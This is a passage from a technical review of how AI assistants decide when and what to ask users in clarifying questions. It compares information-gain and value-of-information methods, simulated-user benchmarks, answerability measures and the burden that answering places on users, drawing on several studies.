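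$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(A \mid q) - \sum_{y} p(y)\,H(A \mid q, y),$$

where $A$ is the answer and $y$ is a book. This is the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that would remain even if the system knew the book. A question gains little if everyone would answer it the same way, or if the answer is a coin toss whichever book the person wants.

Open-ended requests such as "Recommend some coffee shops" have no ready list of possibilities. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) therefore has five different language models answer the request, groups their answers by meaning, and uses the entropy of the groups as a proxy for uncertainty about the request. If four models agree and one doesn't, the entropy is 0.72 bits. The threshold is set just below this, so a single dissenting model is enough to trigger clarification under the entropy test.

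To choose a question, the pipeline writes three candidates, each with a simulated answer. The five models then respond again, given that answer, and the pipeline keeps the question that reduced entropy most. The team calls this reduction information gain, but it is calculated from one answer rather than averaged over the possible answers. On the chart, B would gain 2 bits if the simulated answer was yes and 0.42 if it was no, while its average gain is 0.81. Since A always gains 1 bit, A would beat B three times out of four, depending only on which answer the simulator wrote.

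Yang and colleagues also measure disagreement between responses rather than uncertainty about the intent. This is an advantage in one respect, because intents that lead to the same response add no entropy. But if all five models exported an image of the chart, the entropy would be zero even though a quarter of users need a print file. Because models can agree on an answer to an incomplete request, the team uses another model to judge whether the request is complete.

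Value of information needs utilities as well. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, ranked clarifying questions for posts on three technical help forums, including one for the Ubuntu operating system. Their formula averages over possible answers:

$$\text{EVPI}(q \mid p) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid p, q)\,U(p + a).$$

Here $p$ is the post, $P$ is the probability of an answer and $U(p+a)$ is the usefulness of the post once it includes that answer. EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. The formula gives the usefulness after the answer without subtracting the usefulness of the original post. Subtracting it would lower every question's score equally, so the ranking wouldn't change, but it would matter for deciding whether to ask at all.

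The answers in this study came from real people. Rao and Daumé extracted about 77,000 examples, each with a post, a reader's question, and the reply or edit by the post's author. For each new post, the system takes questions and answers from similar posts. The utilities are less direct, because they come from a neural network that learned to score the post's own answer high and nine answers from similar posts low. "Useful" here therefore means that an answer resembles one the author would give, not that it helped anyone solve the problem.

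REVOIR, the agent that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, estimates the value of asking during the conversation:

1. A language model proposes five readings of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. The agent divides the scores by their total to get probabilities.
2. The model proposes five questions. For each one, it writes the answer that a user with each reading would give, updates the probabilities, drafts a response and scores the response against the readings.
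3. The agent averages these scores and subtracts a charge for long messages. If the best question comes out ahead of responding immediately, the agent asks it.

The agent can also account for a user who will correct a bad response. If the chart's owner can say "No, I need a print file", B is worth less, because the agent would have produced the right file anyway.

### Whether more information brings better results

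The twenty-questions study shows that information gain and success can move in opposite directions. Mazzaccara and colleagues trained the model in two ways. One was plain fine-tuning on dialogues in which every question split the remaining items evenly, and the other was preference training on 55,000 pairs of questions, which taught the model to favour the more informative question in each pair. In the table, success means identifying the item within twenty questions, and gain is the average information gain per question in successful games.

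| Test items and training | Success | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories, untrained | 56.7% | 0.34 bits |
| Familiar categories, fine-tuned | 46.6% | 0.41 bits |
| Familiar categories, preference-trained | 68.9% | 0.45 bits |
| Celebrities, untrained | 71.1% | 0.35 bits |
| Celebrities, fine-tuned | 46.7% | 0.39 bits |
| Celebrities, preference-trained | 72.2% | 0.47 bits |

Fine-tuning made the model's questions more informative, but the model did worse at the game. One plausible reason is that the expected information gain calculation assumes the model rules out items as it receives answers, which Mazzaccara and colleagues call a strong assumption for a language model. A question that splits the remaining items evenly doesn't help if the model doesn't track which half the answer eliminated.

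In a test with 29 items, preference training raised the number of successes from 5 (17.2%) to 9 (31.0%), while the information gain per question fell from 0.31 to 0.28 bits. These counts are too small to support much of a conclusion, though they look like more evidence that success and information gain can diverge.

Chi and colleagues compared CLARINET, which learns to ask questions that improve search results, with baselines that choose questions by information gain or a related measure. During training, a simulated user answered candidate questions about a known book, and the researchers kept the questions whose answers put the book in the top ten search results or raised it by at least ten places. A language model then learned to write similar questions. CLARINET found the right book 17% more often, in relative terms, than the baselines. But the baselines used answers predicted by a fairly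 small model, Flan-T5-base, so better predictions might narrow the difference.

The REVOIR study makes a cleaner comparison. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a second, otherwise identical version of the agent that maximises information gain. Both versions received ambiguous factual questions, and a language model graded their final responses from 0 to 1. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B when the conversation ended at the agent's first response. The budget is the length at which the agent starts to penalise messages.

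| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Respond immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| Value of information, smallest budget | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Value of information, largest budget | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| Correct answer supplied, reworded by the model | 0 | 0.619 |

With the largest budget, the value-based agent closed about 47% of the gap between responding immediately and having the correct answer, compared with about 33% for the information-based agent. The information-based agent also asked more than three additional questions per conversation. Its measure gives credit for reducing uncertainty about the user's intent, even when the response has stopped improving.

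The advantage in correctness is still small, and it doesn't hold everywhere. When the simulated user could correct a bad response, the information-based agent's best score was 0.577 and the value-based agent's was 0.569. The first needed 6.9 questions and corrections to get there, though, and the second 3.6. Choosing by value seems to save questions more reliably than it improves responses. (A brute-force method that sampled twenty attempts at each step and took a vote scored 0.564 when users could not correct it, higher than either agent, but it used over three times as much text as REVOIR's most expensive setting.)

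REVOIR also did well on a benchmark of household tasks, in which an agent prepares meals for a simulated user with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask about preferences satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, compared information gain with measured usefulness. They used study questions that a learner might ask about a textbook chapter, not clarifying questions about a request. A language model played the learner and took an exam after studying different sets of questions and answers. They measured a question's usefulness as the average of the exam score gained by adding it when there was nothing else to study and the score lost by removing it from the full set.

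The correlation between usefulness and information gain was −0.022, indistinguishable from zero. Human ratings of usefulness, by comparison, had a moderate positive correlation with the simulated exam measure. The near-zero correlation is weak evidence about clarifying questions, because an exam covers a whole chapter, while a clarifying question usually tries to settle one point. Lee and colleagues also estimated information gain crudely, from how a model's predicted next words changed after it saw the first word or word fragment of the correct answer. Still, the study suggests that a score with "information gain" in its name needs checking against results before anyone relies on it.

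### When the true intent is not on the list

All these calculations assume that the true intent is among the candidates. Suppose the chart's owner wants to put it in a spreadsheet where colleagues can edit it, and neither file allows that. The system asks question B, and the owner truthfully says no. The system then divides the probability among email, slides and a web page. Its entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.58, and its expected utility rises to 1 because an image would work for all three. The actual utility of an image is 0 because the owner needs an editable chart.

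The twenty-questions game and the book search are designed so that the correct answer is always among the candidates. REVOIR can't guarantee this because a model proposes the five readings. The agent can revise them after each answer, so a missing reading may appear later, but it chooses its first question using only the initial five.

The forum study shows that the choice of candidate questions can affect a result. The ten candidates for each post always included the original question, which a real reader had asked about the post. The team hired ten technical experts to mark the best question for each of 500 posts, with two experts per post. The top choice of Rao and Daumé's model matched at least one expert's choice 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a neural network with the same information and 17.5% for random choice. When the team removed the original question from the candidates,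 the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant.

The experts also rarely agreed on the best question, with agreement of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a question that one expert called best was nearly always acceptable to the other, so a question that scores low against one expert's favourite isn't necessarily bad.

### When the probabilities are wrong

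A system's probabilities are calibrated if the things it gives a 25% probability happen about 25% of the time. If $p$ is the probability that the chart is for a print shop and $p$ is below one half, the value of question B is exactly $p$, because that is how often an image would be the wrong file. A system that puts printing at 5% when the true figure is 25% would therefore value the question at 0.05 instead of 0.25, and would probably skip it even though it is worth asking.

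REVOIR computes its probabilities from scores that a language model writes out as text. A reading that scores 10 gets twice the probability of one that scores 5, whether or not it is twice as likely. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided the probabilities the model assigns to text because these often change with typos and length. Written scores may well be an improvement, but that doesn't make them calibrated.

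Chi and colleagues found a clearer failure in one version of their book search, which updated each book's probability after every answer using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The correct book's ranking got worse as the system asked more questions, whereas with accurate probabilities, more answers should improve it on average. The team blamed accumulating errors, since one wrong or misread answer could shift the probabilities too far for later answers to correct. Summarising the conversation as a new search query worked much better.

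Disagreement between models is not a well-calibrated signal either. On IN3, a benchmark of vague user instructions, 88% of requests are labeled as needing clarification. Yang and colleagues found that sampling several answers from one model marked 34% of requests as unclear, while using several models marked 73%. On another benchmark, CLAMBER, where half the requests need clarification, the figures were 31% and 61%, so using several models overcorrected. One model tends to repeat the same guess, which makes the system look more certain than it should.

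The entropy test and the model that judged whether a request was complete also disagreed on 52% of the training requests, about as often as two coin tosses would. A third model settled these cases, so it decided about half of the training labels.

However, even an imperfect estimate can help to choose a question. Training a model without using information gain to select questions reduced the share of its questions that asked about the right missing detail from 55% to 43% on one benchmark and from 72% to 51% on IN3. A language model judged whether each question matched the reference detail, so the results show that information gain brought questions closer to the reference, but not whether it led to better responses.

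### When people would answer differently

The 1-bit score for A depends on everyone with an email chart answering no. But people also email charts to clients. If half of those users said yes, A would gain only 0.70 bits, less than B's 0.81, and the ranking by information gain would reverse. The destinations and their probabilities are the same as before. The only change is in how people interpret "outside your team", which a system has to predict in order to score the question at all. (Some users can't answer a question at all, which lowers its value further.)

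REVOIR's tests use two simulated users. One is inside the agent and predicts the answers to questions the agent is considering. The other belongs to the benchmark and gives the actual replies. It is GPT-4o-mini, given a description of what the person meant and some background. It must answer in one sentence from that material, or say "That is irrelevant" if the material doesn't contain the answer. The two simulated users have different prompts and, with most of the models tested, use different language models, so the agent can't predict the replies perfectly. But both are still language models, and they may share mistaken ideas about how people talk.

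The team made the benchmark's simulated user less cooperative, so that in a fifth of its replies it ignored the question and said something like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's predictions didn't account for such replies, but it still had the highest correctness when the conversation ended with its first response. The information-based version also held up as the share of these replies rose to 90%, while simpler prompted agents got visibly worse. This is evidence that the method can tolerate some bad predictions, though real users are likely to depart from its predictions in messier ways than giving one of four stock replies.

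Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared the benchmark's simulated user with people. Nine annotators read finished conversations, along with what the user had meant, and decided whether the final response would have satisfied them. The human and simulated verdicts matched in 72 of 89 conversations. The simulated user was stricter on balance. It rejected 18 responses, and people agreed with only 8 of those rejections. A simulated user that rejects acceptable responses makes further clarification look more necessary than it is. The annotators judged only the responses, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether people would have answered the clarifying questions the same way.

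### Scoring by the final result

A benchmark can avoid most of these estimates by letting the system ask and act, then scoring the result. It then needs no list of intents or probabilities, although it still depends on the simulated user's answers. However, the score also depends on how well the system uses those answers. Suppose a system asks question B, is told that the chart is for a print shop, and exports an image anyway. Its average utility stays at 0.75, so the question appears worthless, although a system that used the answer correctly would have gained 0.25.

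In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) tried to separate the decision to ask from the answer that follows. They used PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables. In one, a user asks for the net sales from "cream and other", and the system has to ask which year. They trained two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, on such conversations and tested them on both ambiguous and clear requests.

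| After training | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a question when the request was ambiguous | 68% | 71% |
| Final answer correct, ambiguous requests where the model asked | 28% | 18% |
| Final answer correct, clear requests where the model answered directly | 38% | 36% |

Before training, the models asked clarifying questions about 0.3% and 5% of the ambiguous requests, but they learned when to ask fairly quickly. They were much worse at answering correctly after clarification, and Su and Healey conclude that this is now the bottleneck.

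Their reply rule makes this harder to establish. GPT-4o plays the user and receives a reference question and the reply a user should give. It gives that reply if the system's question has a similar meaning, and otherwise says "irrelevant". The sales table lists both dollars and percentages, so "Do you want dollars or a percentage?" would be a sensible question, but GPT-4o would reply "irrelevant" because the reference question is about the year.

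When a request is ambiguous, asking any question counts as the correct action. The 28% therefore includes conversations in which the model asked the wrong question, was told "irrelevant" and had to guess. If guesses never succeed, the figure is the share of conversations in which the question matched the reference, multiplied by the share of those that ended in a correct answer. A model that matched 40% of the time and then answered 70% of those correctly would score 28%, as would one that matched 70% of the time and then answered 40% correctly. Su and Healey acknowledge that a model may ask about the wrong detail, but their headline measure doesn't distinguish a model that mainly needs better questions from one that mainly needs better answers.

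Llama got only 38% of the clear requests right, even though nothing was missing from them, so poor answering must account for much of the problem. If it did equally well on ambiguous requests once it had the right reply, about 75% of its questions must have matched the reference to produce the 28%. The same calculation gives about 50% for Qwen. These estimates are rough, since ambiguous requests may be harder in other ways, but they suggest that Qwen's questions were a substantial part of its difficulty.

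Researchers could separate the effect of a system's questions from that of its answers by reporting how often the questions matched and how accurate the answers were when they did. They could also test answering alone by giving every system the reference reply and measuring how well it answers. To test the questions alone, they could pass each system's questions and the replies it received to the same answering model, so that any difference in the results comes from what the systems asked.

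Scoring by results can also reward a system for covering every possibility. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked several models "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from five versions of the story. With more than minimal reasoning, this model scored higher when it answered immediately than any of the methods that asked questions, apparently because the grading didn't penalise long responses that contained the right answer. On the chart, a system that exported both files would always include the right one, so B would be worth nothing unless the benchmark deducted enough for leaving the owner to work out which file to use.

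## Whether the user can answer the question

The comparison of questions A and B assumed that every user could answer both. This is reasonable for B, since most people know whether their chart is going to a professional printer. Suppose the system instead asks, "Does the destination need CMYK colour?" Only the print shop needs it, so a yes or no answer splits the four destinations exactly as B does. But suppose half of users, whatever their destination, don't know what CMYK is and say so.

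If the user knows the answer, it provides 0.81 bits on average; otherwise the system learns nothing and exports an image as before. The expected information gain is therefore 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41 bits, and the value of information is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A simulated user whose hidden specification mentions CMYK always knows the answer, so a benchmark with such a user would report an information gain of 0.81 bits and a value of 0.25, and rate the question equal to B.

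Multiplying by the share of users who can answer works only if that share is the same for every destination. In each of the last three rows of this table, half of users can answer, but they are not always the same users.

| Who can answer the CMYK question | Information gain | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.81 bits | 0.25 |
| Half of users at every destination | 0.41 bits | 0.125 |
| All print users and a third of the others | 0.81 bits | 0.25 |
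| No print users and two thirds of the others | 0.31 bits | 0 |

In the third row, only users who need an image would say "I don't know", so that answer is as useful as "no". In the fourth row, the users who need a print file are the ones who can't say so, and they still get an image. The share of users who can answer a question therefore doesn't determine how useful the question is.

### Answerable, relevant, redundant and easy

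A question is answerable if the user can supply the information it asks for. It is relevant if that information would help with the task, redundant if the system already has it, and easy if answering takes little effort. Suppose the task is to export a chart for a print shop. "Who made this chart?" is answerable and easy but irrelevant. "Do you want to export the chart?" is redundant. "What resolution does the print shop require?" is relevant and probably answerable, but it may not be easy, because the user may have to phone the shop.

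*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example of an easy, broad question that achieved nothing. It comes from PACIFIC, the financial conversations that Su and Healey used. A user asks for the operating loss carryforward, and the table gives figures for 2018 and 2019. One system asks for more context, the simulated user repeats the request, and the system gives the wrong figure. Another system asks which period the user means, gets the reply 2019, and answers correctly.

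Real users don't seem to like broad questions much either. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) measured how often people clicked on a search engine's clarifying questions. General templates that suit almost any query were the most common, but their click rates were relatively low. Users who didn't click may still have been able to answer, since clicks measure willingness rather than ability.

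### How CLARITI measures answerability

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model, CLARITI, to ask questions that are both relevant and answerable. The model only writes questions and a separate coding agent fixes the software, so CLARITI can't raise its score by writing better code.

The team first read experts' notes on 112 vague software issues and sorted the missing information into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the fault, and software versions. GPT-5 then labelled the categories present in 500 issues and wrote three shorter versions of each, leaving out randomly chosen categories. It could leave a vague mention of an error or the expected behaviour if removing every mention would read unnaturally. The team checked 50 of the 1,500 rewrites by hand. On a sample of 700, the coding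 agent's success rate without asking questions fell from 43.8% with the full issues to 23.7% with the shortened ones.

The categories can overlap. In the team's worked example, a contributor to the astronomy library Astropy proposes adding a warning now and changing the behaviour in version 5.2. GPT-5 classified this proposal as both expected behaviour and implementation details. The rewrite was supposed to hide the expected behaviour and keep the implementation details, but it dropped the whole proposal. It also ended with three questions for other developers that the contributor had not asked, which turned a definite request into an open discussion.

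The team used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, to find out which categories matter. Error information had the strongest association with success (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), while expected behaviour had 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so the team treats the order as a trend.

The researchers also argue that the information people most often leave out is not the information that matters most, but their figures conflict. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the vague issues and error information from 33%, while the frequency table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most important, and the argument mostly fails. Of five annotated issues in the appendix, four lack expected behaviour and three lack error information. That is far too few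 issues to settle which version is right, so neither figure is safe to cite without a correction.

A question is answerable if the full issue contains the answer and the shortened one does not. It is unanswerable if neither contains the answer, and redundant if the shortened issue already does. GPT-5 judges questions by this rule, but it is also instructed to mark broad requests such as "provide more details" as not answerable, although the team elsewhere calls these easy to answer. The score therefore reflects both whether a user could answer the question and how specific it is.

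The team compared answerable and unanswerable questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, and grouped the differences into four traits. (A stack trace, in the first row, lists the function calls in progress when a program failed.)

| Trait | Answerable example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for concrete evidence | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
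| Asks for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Keeps the scope small | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Asks for something the user can do or observe | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

This is sensible advice, but the traits separate the two groups only weakly, with median effect sizes between 0.07 and 0.11. The traits also partly reflect what people write in bug reports. Reporters often paste error messages and rarely describe the order in which internal components run, so a question about the error is more likely to match the document, whether or not the user also knows the order.

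As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. The researchers suggest that extra questions add irrelevant material to the agent's context. But the models chose how many questions to ask, so the issues with more questions may have been harder.

### Training a model to ask answerable questions

CLARITI began as Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The team first trained it on 3,000 example sets of questions, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes questions and receives a score. The score has four parts:

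1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the shortened issue does not already answer.
2. Diversity is the share that do not resemble other questions in the same set or in recent sets for other issues.
3. Answerability is the share that the full issue answers.
4. Relevance is the average weight of the information requested, with weights based on the Shapley values.

The final reward is the plain average:

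$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}}).$$

A set that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two parts gets no credit for the later ones. The redundancy check has to come before the answerability check, so that a set can't score well by asking for information the report already gives. For example, if the report states that the build fails with exit code 1, "What exit code does the build return?" is certain to be answerable from the full issue.

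The final test used 250 shortened issues, with answers taken from the full versions. The table includes the team's ablations, which are versions trained without part of the method. The last column is the number of questions times the answerability score, which gives a rough count of answerable questions per issue.

| System | Success | Answerability | Questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
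| No questions | 22.4% | – | 0 | 0 |
| First training step only | 24.2% | 0.382 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| No answerability reward | 24.4% | 0.341 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| No relevance reward | 32.0% | 0.390 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 0.373 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 0.339 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 0.369 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Full issue | 41.6% | – | 0 | – |

CLARITI solved 92 issues and GPT-5 solved 89, so the two did about equally well. The more solid result is that CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. The team also says that CLARITI recovers 88% of the success possible with the full issue, but that figure includes all the issues the agent could solve without asking. The full text made 48 additional issues solvable. CLARITI's questions recovered the equivalent of 36 of these (75%), and GPT-5's recovered the equivalent of 33 (69%).

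### What the ablations do and don't support

CLARITI scored 0.373 on answerability, so nearly two thirds of its questions failed the test it was trained to pass. GPT-5 scored practically the same without that training. CLARITI's efficiency therefore probably comes from what it asks about. It asks about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5, and the team itself points to this difference.

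Vijayvargiya and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent. They base it on the version trained without the answerability reward, which solved only 24.4% of the issues, close to the 22.4% for asking nothing. But removing the reward lowered the answerability score only from 0.373 to 0.341. GPT-5 nano had a slightly lower answerability score than that but solved 29.6% of the issues, and the model that had completed only the first training step had a higher score than CLARITI but solved 24.2%.

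The question counts don't support the explanation. GPT-5 asked about 3.2 unanswerable questions per issue, roughly twice as many as the version without the answerability reward, and still solved far more issues. The two versions that each lacked one reward asked about the same number of answerable questions, but their success rates differ by 7.6 points, and the one that did worse had the higher relevance score. The 24.4% success rate is slightly above the rate for asking nothing, so this comparison is no evidence that the questions did harm.

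The fall from 36.8% to 24.4% is 31 issues, which is too many to dismiss as luck in the choice of issues. Removing the reward may well have made the questions worse in some way that the answerability score doesn't capture. With one result for each version, though, the accidents of a particular training run could also be responsible. (The 24.2% figure has a separate problem: it would be 60.5 issues out of 250, so either it contains an error or the team used a different sample.)

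All the answers in these tests came from a simulated user that reads the full issue. The judge uses the same issue to decide whether a question is answerable, so "answerable" means that the simulated user can answer the question from the issue. The researchers acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the issue contains.

### Users who don't match the document

The chart's owner can differ from the hidden specification in several ways. The table shows what a document-based test returns in each case.

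| The owner | Question | Specification | Test result | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more | "Should the background be white?" | Silent | Unanswerable | Answers at once |
| Knows less | "Does it need CMYK?" | "In CMYK" | Answerable | Can't say |
| Could find out | "What resolution does the shop require?" | Silent | Unanswerable | Phones the shop |
| Hasn't decided | "Colour or black and white?" | "In colour" | Answerable | Wants to see both |
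| Is confidently wrong | "Does it need CMYK?" | "In CMYK" | Answerable | Says no |

The test gets all five wrong, some by being too strict and others by being too lenient. It is too strict when the owner knows more than the specification says, as in the earlier case of the coloured paper. Using an overly strict test in training does lasting damage, because the model learns to avoid a question that people could easily answer.

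An owner who knows less has the opposite effect. CLARITI's rule is fairly safe for the people who wrote the original reports, since they evidently had the information at the time, but it is less safe for someone whose request is short because they know nothing more. For example, someone exporting a chart for their manager may not know what the manager told the print shop, even if the benchmark's specification includes it.

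The third case occurs in the CLARITI study itself, in an issue about a fault in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. GPT-5 asked the reporter to print the chart's axis limits and to try again with numbers in place of text labels. The judge marked all of GPT-5's questions on this issue unanswerable because the original report didn't contain the results. CLARITI asked nothing, which the team describes as the better policy. Yet a reporter with the failing program at hand could probably have run both checks in a few minutes. Both requests fit the fourth trait of answerable questions, since they ask for something the user can do.

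An undecided user needs a different kind of simulator, because the answer doesn't exist when the conversation starts. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) builds a tree of intents from a finished piece of work, with general wishes at the top and specific ones below. The simulated user begins with only a few general wishes. If the system asks about a wish the user hasn't discovered, or shows a draft that satisfies it, the user discovers it and can then state it. Seeing something unsuitable can also help by narrowing the possibilities. A question can become answerable during the conversation, which a fixed test of the document would miss. But because the tree comes from a finished work, the simulated user can discover only what that work contains.

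*Beyond expert users* (2026) applies a similar idea to shopping. Its simulator keeps a growing list of product features that the shopper knows are important, and writes each message from that list alone. No exchange can reveal more than five features. In *AcCoRD* (2026), some of the user's preferences stay hidden until the agent brings them up. An optional second model call checks that the simulator hasn't revealed one too soon.

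The last case, a confident mistake, can do more harm than "I don't know". Suppose the half of users who don't understand CMYK guess instead, and are right half the time. Each answer then has a 75% chance of being correct. If the user says yes, the chart is equally likely to need either file, so switching to a print file gains nothing on average. If the user says no, an image is still the best choice. The expected utility is 0.75, the same as without asking, so the value of the question falls from 0.125 to 0, even though its information gain is still 0.14 bits.

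Mistakes of this kind are common enough in bug reports to worry developers. *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of developers on three large software projects, who ranked errors in the steps to reproduce a fault among the most severe problems they faced. On one of them, the programming tool Eclipse, users filed 205 reports under Windows that were later moved to Linux. A simulator that copies its answers from a correct specification never makes such mistakes.

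### What people leave unanswered

Zimmermann and colleagues also asked people who report bugs which information was hardest to provide. The survey went only to people who had filed at least 25 reports, so most of the 215 who gave consistent responses were experienced. They found test cases hardest, and also had difficulty with stack traces, code examples and steps to reproduce. Two of CLARITI's model questions ask for a stack trace and for a short script that demonstrates the fault.

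Reporters largely knew what developers needed. The two groups' rankings of the most helpful information had a correlation of 0.839, where 1 is perfect agreement. But there was almost no correlation between what developers found most important and what reporters provided. This suggests that details are often missing from real reports because they were hard to get. In CLARITI's test issues, by contrast, the reporter supplied the details and GPT-5 removed them, so every question that counts as answerable asks for something the reporter had already managed to provide. The same questions would probably get fewer answers on reports that were vague from the start.

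Breu, Premraj and colleagues (2010), in *Information Needs in Bug Reports*, counted what happened to 940 questions that people asked in 600 reports from Eclipse and Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. About 68% received a response. These are the rates for five of the eight kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Questions | Received a response |
|---|---|---|
| How to correct the fault | 240 | 78.8% |
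| Debugging | 176 | 66.5% |
| Clarification of the report | 114 | 63.2% |
| Missing information | 143 | 62.2% |
| Whether the fault still occurs | 68 | 55.9% |

After the team adjusted for multiple comparisons, only questions about corrections differed significantly from the rest. Response rates also depended on who was asked. Mozilla developers responded to 72.2% of the questions they were asked and Mozilla users to 50.0%, while Eclipse users responded to 69.3%. Eclipse is a tool for programmers, so its users probably understood more of what developers asked. A document-based test would give the same result for both groups. These figures count any response, however poor, so they don't measure how many questions people answered correctly.

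The answer rate looks much lower on question-and-answer websites. In *Analysing Clarification in Asynchronous Information-Seeking Conversations*, Tavakoli, Zamani and colleagues studied comments on three Stack Exchange sites, covering finance, English usage and science fiction. Between 85% and 90% of possible clarifying questions went unanswered. But the researchers counted nearly every comment with a question mark from someone other than the original poster as a possible clarifying question. When annotators read a sample, only 46% to 72% were real clarifying questions, depending on the site, and the rest included jokes and suggestions. The researchers also counted only replies that named the person who asked, so they would have missed posters who responded by editing the original post.

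When someone replied to a real clarifying question, the answer was informative more than 90% of the time. The annotators didn't count a reply as informative if it was wrong because the poster had misunderstood the question. People who reply can therefore usually answer the question, but they chose which questions to answer, so the figure can't be applied to the ones they skipped. The kind of question made little difference to whether the poster answered it.

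Delay seems to matter too. *BRQGen* (2026) examined requests for information in two open-source projects, the home-automation system Home Assistant and the Brave browser. In both, the requests that got no response from the report's author had come substantially later than those that got one. The study recommends asking as soon as someone submits a report. The delay may not have caused the silence, since late requests may have concerned more difficult faults. But a person can plausibly forget what they did or lose access to the software, while a simulated user has the same document however late the question comes.

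These records show that people didn't answer, but rarely show why. Breu and colleagues examined 27 unanswered questions and found that some had become irrelevant as the discussion moved on, but most asked for information that developers needed. In one Mozilla bug report, the reporter ignored several questions until a developer warned that the team might close the report. The reporter then answered some of them, and the developers quickly resolved the bug.

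## What answering costs the user

User burden is the time, reading, thought and interruption involved in answering a question, even when the user knows the answer. Suppose the chart's owner is in a meeting when the system asks where the chart is going. They have to stop listening, remember the chart, read the question, work out the answer, and then catch up with the meeting. More questions and longer ones add to the burden, but a short question can also be hard. "What resolution does the print shop require?" is quick to read but may require a phone call to answer. Repetition also adds to the burden, because an owner who has already mentioned the print shop gains nothing by mentioning it again.

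### A price per question

The simplest way to account for burden is to subtract a price from the value of information:

$$\text{net value}(q) = \text{VoI}(q) - c.$$

The penalty $c$ for asking a question is in the same units as utility. On the chart, a penalty of 0.1 means the owner would accept a 10-percentage-point higher chance of getting the wrong file in order to avoid the question.

Question B, "Is it for professional printing?", has a value of 0.25, so it is worth asking if the burden of answering it is below that. Question A, "Will it be published outside your team?", has no value, so it is never worth asking. Asking both gives the system 1.5 bits of information, nearly twice the 0.81 bits from B alone, but the value is still 0.25 and the owner has to answer two questions. If the burden is 0.1 per question, B alone has a net value of 0.15 and the pair has 0.05. At 0.15 per question,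 the pair is worse than asking nothing.

A penalty for each question also counts against questions that some users can't answer, because those users still have to read the question and reply that they don't know. The CMYK question had a value of 0.125 when half of users understood it, so it is worth asking only if the penalty is below 0.125.

A simulated user's patience setting is a crude model of the burden of answering questions, in effect imposing no penalty up to a limit and an infinite penalty beyond it. A system tested against such a user has no reason to ask fewer questions until it nears the limit.

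### Limiting the number of questions

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such limits on eight language models, using 382 customer-service tasks involving retail orders, air travel, telephone support and online shopping. GPT-5.5 played the user, who opened with a general goal and gave details only when asked. An *interruption budget* capped the number of messages in which a model could ask for something optional. Requests that company policy required, such as identity checks, didn't count. Once a model used up its budget, the software blocked further questions and told it to proceed with reasonable defaults.

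The team measured burden with a *user-attention cost*, which adds two surcharges to the number of messages:

$$A = \sum_q \left[\,1 + \left(1 - \frac{r(q)}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v(q)}{10}\right)\right].$$

Here $r(q)$ is a readability score from 0 to 20 and $v(q)$ is a value score from 0 to 10, both assigned by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A readable message is short, has a clear purpose, asks one thing, avoids jargon, and is concrete about any action it requests. A valuable question asks for something that the task needs, the conversation lacks, the agent can't look up, and the user can supply. The model's input doesn't include the user's reply. A message with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1.4 units, and the worst possible message costs 3.

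The second penalty depends more on whether a question was useful than on how much effort it took to answer. A pointless question already fails to improve the result, and this formula penalizes it further on the assumption that people find pointless questions more tiring than useful ones.

### Checking the cost against people

Two professional annotators tested that assumption by comparing 120 pairs of finished conversations, without seeing the costs or which system produced them. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher attention cost as the more tiring one 75% of the time (95% confidence interval 64.5% to 84.9%). They gave the same overall answer on 95 of the 120 pairs (79%), so the cost matched their judgments about as well as could be expected.

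In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions than the other. The annotators said that conversation's questions were more burdensome 90.8% of the time, but they found the conversation more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. The number of questions is therefore a weak guide to how tiring a conversation seems.

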